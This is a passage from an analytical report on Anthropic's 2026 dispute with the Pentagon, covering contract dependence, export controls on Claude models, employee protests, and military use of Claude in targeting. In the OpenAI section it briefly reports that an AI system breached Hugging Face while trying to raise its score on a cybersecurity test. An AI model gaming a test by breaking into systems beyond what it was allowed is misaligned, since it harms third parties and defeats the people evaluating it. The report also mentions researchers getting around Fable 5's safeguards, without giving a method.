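| Anthropic, July 2025 to June 2026 | About $19.7 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.07 billion | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The ceiling shares overstate the contracts' importance, since Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and the Pentagon didn't have to spend the full amount. Spread evenly, the ceiling came to $50 million every six months, which would have been 4.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the half-year before it signed and 0.3 percent a year later. The contract may have seemed significant in July 2025, but the company was quickly outgrowing it by the time of the ultimatum.

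Anthropic also earned money from the Pentagon indirectly, through companies such as Palantir. Its executives told the court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Even $900 million would be less than 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate. By comparison, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company estimated 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

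The prospect of later contracts doesn't make Anthropic much more financially dependent on the government. IBM put all federal AI obligations in 2026 at $7.2 billion, and winning a tenth of that would have brought Anthropic about 2 percent of its revenue. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) claims that the company "still relies heavily on federal contracts", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

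xAI may be in a different position. Its own Pentagon award was as small as the others, but it now belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites. A quarrel over Grok could put a much older and larger business with the government at risk.

### Why a small contract can expose a large business

A developer can lose far more than the Pentagon pays it, because many of its other customers and partners also work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic would have been a disaster for the company if it had stood. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, and all three supply the Pentagon. Some customers would have bought Claude directly instead, but Anthropic also rents computing power from all three. Dina lists commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon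 and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years. These are part of at least $518 billion of planned infrastructure spending, about 80 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity.

In resource dependence theory's terms, computing power is a critical resource for Anthropic, but the Pentagon's money is not. The Pentagon could gain great leverage over the company by threatening the defense work of Anthropic's cloud providers, but the threat would also hurt those providers. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. A ban that ruined Anthropic would have cost some of the Pentagon's own suppliers a lot of money.

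Ordinary customers are freer to leave, and many of Anthropic's largest have no long-term contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the prospectus warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

In June, Roytburg questioned whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion took full account of the government's willingness to switch off its main product. Investors turned out to be less worried. Five months later, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in the largest public offering ever, and they closed at $97 on the first day of trading. Rijo reports that the founders control 50.1 percent of the vote and that a trust elects most of the board, so shareholders who wanted the company to resolve its dispute with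 the Pentagon would have trouble forcing it to.

Hold-up in Williamson's sense probably played a smaller part. Anthropic had put money and time into Claude Gov, cleared staff and an 18-month review for its facility clearance. Commercial customers have little use for any of these. The company hasn't published what they cost, but it was willing to lose much of their value when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A company with a few dozen employees might accept such terms to protect a similar investment.

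### What it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic much more than one would guess from the payments. Fortune (2026) reported that it had committed only about $2 million directly to the company, yet gave itself six months to phase out Claude to avoid disrupting critical operations. The military was using the model in the Iran war at the time.

To replace a model, staff have to find every tool that sends requests to it, directly or indirectly, and check that the replacement gives acceptable answers and meets the rules for handling data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to take much the same steps when they lost access to two Claude models in June. On a classified network, the new model also needs security approval, and analysts have to learn where it tends to go wrong.

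Suppose a command has 40 tools built on Claude, and a team needs three weeks to move each one to another model and test it. Five teams would take 24 weeks. If the command already had a second model approved and a standard set of tests, each tool might take one week, and the same teams could finish in eight weeks.

In mid-June, a little over 100 days after the order to remove Anthropic's models, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off them, Roytburg reported. The department didn't define a workflow, so a tool that formats memos could count the same as one that ranks targets. Still, Claude was evidently replaceable within months, which limited the leverage that the Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic.

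In the same announcement, the department said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected this, since finding other sources is an obvious way to reduce dependence. Ten days earlier, NSPM-11 had made buying from several vendors a general policy. The drawback is that the Pentagon has to test and approve models that it may hardly use.

Having several vendors protects the Pentagon from depending on any one company, but not from a limit that all of them share. The government still can't build comparable models itself.

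### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and could then use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the Wall Street Journal, traces the government's action to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised with the White House. Amazon was one of Anthropic's biggest investors and suppliers, and it also sold competing models.

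Officials first tried persuasion. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, and that it required Anthropic to get a license before sharing two of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, with any foreign national anywhere in the world. This included people living in the United States on temporary visas and some of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users'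 nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the newer letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

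The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A more basic question was whether using Claude counts as an export. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But the department had earlier said potential access to technology was not a release, and had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members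 thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government could respond that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by collecting the model's answers, or that some answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyberweapons. Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, more so than the supply-chain designation. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

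The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said Amazon's finding could make a cyberweapon work and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability normal in any model built to write secure code. Anthropic's case was stronger on the public evidence, although officials may have known things they didn't publish.

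Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

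The company also promised to give government testers more early access to its most capable models, assign staff to help them, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic had long favored government testing. Even so, Anthropic responded more quickly to the order than it had to the Pentagon's threats. Lutnick could close the market for its best product, while the contract Hegseth could offer or withhold was worth about 1 percent of its revenue.

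Lutnick's position also had a weakness. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly.

### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February, can instead make a company supply something it would rather not. The act dates from the Korean War, and the government most often uses it to get priority on orders for products that a company already sells. The act also allows the president to require companies to accept contracts and to direct how they distribute goods and services. Officials have rarely used the power over distribution since the 1950s, and courts have hardly tested it. President Biden had used a milder part of the act to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests.

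Whether the Pentagon could have forced Anthropic to drop its two limits on Claude depends partly on whether Claude without them counts as a different product. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that companies may normally reject an order for something they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could argue that Claude without the limits was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the product and that it offered no one Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favors the government.

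An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and Anthropic could argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects. In a similar dispute in 2016, under a different law, a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

The threat could have been useful to Hegseth even if he would have lost in court. James Baker, a former military appeals judge quoted by Rozenshtein, observed that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a result. In this case, Amodei refused despite the threat.

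### What the contract itself adds

The table compares the government's main ways of putting pressure on a developer.

| Government action | Does the developer need to be a defense supplier? | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End a contract or decline to renew it | Yes | The Pentagon stopped buying Claude |
| Exclude a product from Pentagon supply chains | No, but the loss is small unless contractors use the product | Anthropic's exclusion remains in force |
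| Restrict exports | No | Anthropic withdrew two models for up to 19 days |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | No | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it |
| Ask a developer to hold back a model | No | Anthropic refused; officials also asked OpenAI |

Most of these powers would remain if every developer gave up defense work. The June order concerned a product for the general public, and it came after Anthropic had lost its place as a Pentagon supplier. OpenAI faced similar pressure despite its contract. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

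The contract dispute may still have made the order more likely or more severe. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. OpenAI received a request instead of an order. But Anthropic had reportedly refused a request before it received the order, so that refusal, rather than the contract dispute, may explain the difference.

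Contracts add to the pressure on developers by giving officials something to demand. The Pentagon had no reason to care about Anthropic's limits on Claude until it wanted to use the model for everything the law allowed. Once it depended on Claude, it had a reason to consider forcing Anthropic to provide it, which it would have been very unlikely to do for a product it had never tried.

A supplier that keeps its limits also risks exclusion under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read "deny" in the 2018 law as simply declining to allow something. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that, under this reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a risk.

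The contract causes only a small part of a large developer's dependence on the state. It matters more to a company that has built a product mainly for the military and sells it mostly through other contractors. Such a company has good reason to settle its limits before it starts building, when refusing a demand would cost it $10 million rather than the $40 million it would cost later.

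## Whether suppliers keep speaking and acting for themselves

A developer that could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's business may still avoid annoying the Pentagon. The argument for supplying the government depends on suppliers staying candid, while critics expect them to go quiet about the government, loosen their own rules to suit it, or adopt its opinions. All of this happened to some degree between 2024 and 2026, though usually with more than one plausible cause.

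### Other reasons to go quiet or change course

Suppose a company's model mistakes buses for troop carriers, and the company stops discussing the fault publicly once it has a contract. It may be afraid of losing the contract. Its engineers may have fixed the fault, or its lawyers may have told everyone that the program is classified. It may also be complaining every week to an official who can do something about it.

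The company might delete its ban on night use when the Pentagon asks. A better camera could justify that, and so could a rival dropping the same ban, since keeping it would then make the company look fussy to all its customers. But if the company deletes the ban a week after the request and nobody has retested the model, the request is the likely reason.

Changes of opinion are the hardest to trace to a contract. The company's chief executive might start saying that the United States has to deploy military AI quickly because its enemies will. The executive may have adopted the customer's view, but may instead be reacting to a new war, or may have always thought so and reporters have only now begun to ask. If executives at companies without defense contracts change their minds at the same time, the contract is probably not the cause.

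### Anthropic while it was a supplier

Anthropic disagreed with the Trump administration in public through most of 2025. In January, about two months after the Palantir deal, Amodei described Stargate, an AI investment project Trump had promoted, as "chaotic". He also opposed Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. That spring the company lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and in June Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its award in July. In September Amodei criticized the administration's chip export policy and called for stronger restrictions.

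In September, Anthropic's usage policy clashed with surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which annoyed White House officials. In October David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would hold back its competitors. Amodei published a rebuttal that included some views he shared with Vice President JD Vance, and in December he went to Washington to repair relations.

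Anthropic's Pentagon contract did not quickly stop it from criticizing the government. This evidence is limited because the criticism concerned chip exports and state AI laws, which are not the Pentagon's responsibility. It mostly annoyed people in the White House, who didn't manage the contract. The October rebuttal may show the company starting to soften, but people under attack tend to stress common ground, so Amodei may not have changed his mind.

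Anthropic's own rules moved closer to what its customer wanted. The company made exceptions for intelligence analysis in 2024, reportedly planned to allow cyber operations in 2025, and gave up most of its remaining restrictions that fall when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Better models might justify the cyber plan, as Axios' source claimed, but they don't explain the last change as well, because the Pentagon wanted every restriction gone at once, whether or not Claude had improved. This is the critics' best evidence in Anthropic's record. But the company kept two limits and lost the account over them.

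### Anthropic after the designation

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026 was a rough test of whether the contract had been restraining the company. If it had, Anthropic should have become blunter about the military afterwards.

Anthropic did not become much blunter about the Iran war. In a June interview, Amodei said that if the military had used Claude in the strike on the Iranian school, that would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. This was consistent with the company's earlier position, since its limits had never covered attacks in which people chose the targets. He may also have been careful because Anthropic, which had lost one contract, was still in court and still wanted government work, but it is hard to say. After Judge Lin's ruling in August, a spokesperson said the company was focused on "working productively with the government", according to Huamani (2026),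 in *Judge*.

Anthropic was much more outspoken about the speed of AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes a company statement favoring "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The blogger was suspicious, noting that a pause would hold competitors back while Anthropic kept earning billions in revenue. Around the same time, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise but very slow tree.

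On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he asked democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, and would govern the pace of the most advanced models generally. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

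He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, so training of its next model would begin in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Unlike a call for new laws, a delay requires a sacrifice from the company. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

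Current Pentagon suppliers were saying similar things, though losing the Pentagon's business may have made all this easier for Anthropic to say. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reported that within hours of the September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted the four biggest AI labs as endorsing a slower pace that day. OpenAI and xAI had Pentagon agreements and Anthropic did not, so the contracts can't explain who spoke up.

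The White House accord came less than three weeks later. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That sounds like a retreat from the September 12 position. If so, Amodei retreated along with Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, although he had no Pentagon contract to protect. In November he praised parts of the White House's work, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but still asked for binding law.

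An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic used its red lines to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens its market position. This may be true, but it doesn't make the company less independent, because a developer that profits from a reputation for caution has a commercial reason to resist a customer who wants it to be less cautious.

### OpenAI disagrees with its new customer

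OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in the same announcement that described its own classified deal. Its answer to whether Anthropic should be designated was "No, and we have made our position on this clear to the government." OpenAI kept the contract, so a supplier could publicly contradict the Pentagon on something Hegseth cared about without visible penalty.

OpenAI took a fairly small risk by objecting, because the Pentagon had just dropped one of its main AI suppliers and was very unlikely to drop another the next day. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to object, since officials could use the same label against it in a later dispute. And it was criticizing how the Pentagon treated a company, which is easier than criticizing how the Pentagon uses AI.

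On the underlying dispute, OpenAI was closer to its customer, the Pentagon. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails". *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman later said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, and that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman's remark resembles the Pentagon's own complaint about private companies making military policy. He may well have believed it before OpenAI had a classified contract, but the contract made the belief convenient.

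Some customers then boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and lawyers criticized the published clauses in detail. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal looked opportunistic and sloppy. On March 2 OpenAI published the added limits on surveillance. A developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users depends on them as well as on the government, and in this case pressure from users moved OpenAI away from the Pentagon's position.

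OpenAI's public position on safety also became more cautious while it was a supplier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The intruder was an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The breach evidently influenced his position more than anything the Pentagon wanted.

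### What Google and xAI did not say

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, is the closest example of the silence that critics predict. In late February 2026 he wrote on social media that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and discourages free expression. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Transformer reported that Dean and chief executive Sundar Pichai did not comment on the deal when the news broke, although both posted that day to celebrate the 20th anniversary of Google Translate.

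Dean had spoken on this subject two months earlier, so he must have thought it mattered. But executives who lose an internal argument usually keep quiet about it, whoever the customer is. Dean may have opposed the deal in private, or decided that the sentence about "appropriate human oversight" was good enough.

Google's management told its staff very little about its Pentagon deal. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted the company would not give in to the Pentagon's demands. On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote in a routine internal newsletter that Google supported the "consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but he did not mention the deal. The next day, after the news was out, he told employees that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments, according to the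 Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

Google removed its pledge against weapons five months before its first direct Pentagon award, so dependence on that award can't have been the reason. Possible reasons include the hope of winning defense work and the competition with other countries that Google cited. By April 2026, Google may also have feared the consequences of refusing the government's terms. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, noted that Google could defend the terms it accepted by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing them. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, made a similar point in July when he told Lin that the government's actions threatened to "chill speech and debate". If Google was reacting to Anthropic's punishment, that punishment influenced its behavior more than its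 own contract did.

xAI is harder to judge. It accepted the Pentagon's terms, and its clearest statement on safety in this period is probably Musk's three-word endorsement of Amodei. If xAI has not complained about surveillance or autonomous weapons, it may be protecting SpaceX's much larger government business. It may also have never wanted limits on either, in which case it has nothing to complain about.

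### What employees changed

Employees don't negotiate with the Pentagon, so they can sometimes say what their managers won't. They also have leverage, because a company that loses enough of its best researchers falls behind. Amodei described this pressure in his November essay. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he wrote, soon become much more interested in the practice.

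Pressure from employees worked at Google in 2018, when roughly 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven's use of AI to analyze drone footage, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract end and was wary of defense work for years, although other companies took over the project.

In 2026 Google's staff got much less. The Decoder reported that in February more than 100 of the company's AI employees asked Dean to adopt Anthropic's two red lines. A separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It began with nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signers, almost 400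 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

The letter against classified work reached Pichai on April 27 with more than 600 signers, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). One concern, Quartz (2026) explained, was that they would have no way of knowing how the military used their technology. Google signed the contract the same day. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders.

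The table lists the main protests and what management did next, which doesn't prove that the protests were the cause.

| Date | Protest | People involved | What management did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google petition against Project Maven | About 4,000 | Let the contract end and published AI principles |
| 2024 | Google protests against Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel | Not known | Fired more than two dozen employees |
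| February 2026 | Letter to Jeff Dean at Google | More than 100 | Signed a deal without firm limits in April |
| February and March 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 | OpenAI added limits on surveillance; Google signed its deal |
| March 2026 | Court brief for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI staff | More than 30 | No known change |
| April 2026 | Letter to Sundar Pichai at Google | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal the same day |
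| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", staff of several developers | More than 1,200 | Leaders of several developers endorsed a slower pace in September |

OpenAI's March amendment is the clearest gain, though staff share the credit with customers and outside lawyers. It didn't satisfy everyone. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, Nolan reported. She thought the company had deliberated too little about spying on Americans without judicial oversight and letting weapons kill without human approval.

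Google's employees had lost some of their bargaining power since 2018. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard about the Pentagon deal. Management could also now point out that nearly every competitor had accepted similar terms.

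The July statement was less confrontational. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In an early tally, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, while xAI was conspicuously missing (thezvi, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The size of each workforce was estimated from LinkedIn.

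Anthropic, the company without a Pentagon contract, had the highest share of signers. This is better explained by Anthropic attracting people who already worry about AI, and by the signers there agreeing with their boss. The numbers also fit the idea that defense suppliers discourage dissent, but 350 people at OpenAI signed even though their employer had a classified contract.

### Why silence is hard to observe

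Even the contracts that The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted, and outsiders can't read most of the advice that the companies give the Pentagon. A developer that is quiet in public may be warning officials regularly in private. An employee with a security clearance who finds a fault in a classified system could break the law by describing it to a reporter.

Researchers could compare suppliers with companies that have no defense contracts. Suppose suppliers average 10 public statements a year criticizing military AI before they sign a contract and 6 afterwards, while the other companies' average falls from 10 to 7 over the same period, perhaps because the press has lost interest. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the contracts account for only 1 of the 4 statements a year that suppliers stopped making.

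That comparison could still miss most of the effect. For example, the suppliers may have averaged 14 statements a year until they started looking for defense work, then cut back to 10 to seem like good partners. Researchers who started counting a year before the signing would miss that earlier drop. There are also very few frontier developers to compare. Four of them received their Pentagon awards within a month of one another in 2025, which leaves Meta as almost the only large American developer to compare them with.

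Internal documents would be better evidence. The lawsuit over Anthropic's designation brought out three months of emails, but they came from a company that had decided to speak. To show self-censorship, researchers would need something like a draft warning and a manager's note asking to hold it until after the contract renewal. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes might find such a draft if it concerned an ordinary commercial model. If it concerned classified work, the only people outside management likely to see it would be employees with clearances, who have the most to lose by talking about it.

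## What changes when one developer refuses and others supply

Even a supplier that speaks its mind may do more harm with its models than its advice does good. Defenders of the contracts often answer that the harm would happen anyway, because another company would sell the Pentagon a similar model. This is the replacement argument:

1. If a careful developer refuses to supply a model, a less careful one will supply the same capability.
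2. Refusing therefore prevents no harm.
3. Refusing also costs the careful developer its influence over how officials use the model.
4. So the careful developer should supply.

The argument that one developer's refusal changes nothing because a rival will supply the military instead depends on four assumptions that people rarely state. The rival's model must be equally capable and immediately available. The refusal must not change the rival's terms of supply or what other companies can win from the Pentagon in later talks. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 tested all four assumptions, though what it could have prevented depends on what the military was doing with Claude.

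### What the military did with Claude

Anthropic never objected to military work as such. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) described Amodei as committed to defending the country while holding to his two limits. The harm to weigh therefore includes uses the company approved of.

On January 3, 2026, US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said that the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it. Axios could not establish what Claude did, but the military had earlier used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that the raid killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel. Scientific American reported that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir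 about the raid and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

The evidence is firmer for the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials had publicly said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Claude was one component of Maven, and accounts of its role differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Claude was used for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said Claude only scanned and summarized documents for Maven, which could itself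 suggest targets. Some reports may have credited Claude with the work of the whole system.

On February 28, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, US officials told The Intercept (2026) that the preliminary finding of the Pentagon's own inquiry was a "targeting error". The military had mistaken the school for part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, using coordinates that were long out of date. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October.

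The military had chances to catch the mistake. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to Los Angeles Times findings reported by The Decoder. CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

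Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists, and thought AI might have spotted the school by comparing satellite images. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Both accounts could be right. People left the school listed as a military base in the records, and software then moved the record onto a target list in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. Neither account shows that Claude handled the record.

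| Event | On the record | Reported by unnamed sources | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela raid, January 2026 | US forces captured Maduro | The military used Claude during the raid | What Claude did |
| Iran war, from February 2026 | The Pentagon relied on Maven for targeting | Claude helped with intelligence and target identification | How many attacks depended on Claude's work |
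| Minab school strike, February 28 | A UN mission found that a US airstrike hit the school | Old data caused the error; Maven recommended the site | Whether Claude processed anything about the school |

In June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know how the military had used its models. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's limits, because "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had followed this principle. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he couldn't know whether it had without knowing what Claude did. That objection is fair, but he was right that such a use would not have crossed the limits, which cover who makes the decision but not how carefully they make it.

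Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" at such speeds. The pace alone doesn't prove that this happened, since 20 people dividing the work could spend five minutes on each target and finish in a little over four hours. But a reviewer looking at an outdated record of a naval base has little reason to object, however long the review takes.

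The replacement argument is most convincing for targeting with human approval, which Anthropic's limits allowed and the known terms of OpenAI and Google also allow. Changing the supplier would not have removed AI from the process that led to Minab.

### How soon others replaced Claude

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported that the Pentagon was discussing classified access with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so these companies would probably have gained that access whatever Anthropic did.

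The Pentagon wanted several models. This is a problem for the replacement argument, which depends on the contract being one job that goes to either a careful developer or a careless one. If Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would have used Claude alongside rival models, and an analyst whose request Claude refused could have tried Grok.

Replacing Claude took about half a year, although signing another supplier took a day. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved faster and said that month that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

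On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for classified networks, and Oracle became the eighth a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the eight were still settling details and that the Pentagon gave no date for their models to arrive. In June, the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, Emil Michael said the move off Claude on classified systems was about 90 percent complete and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

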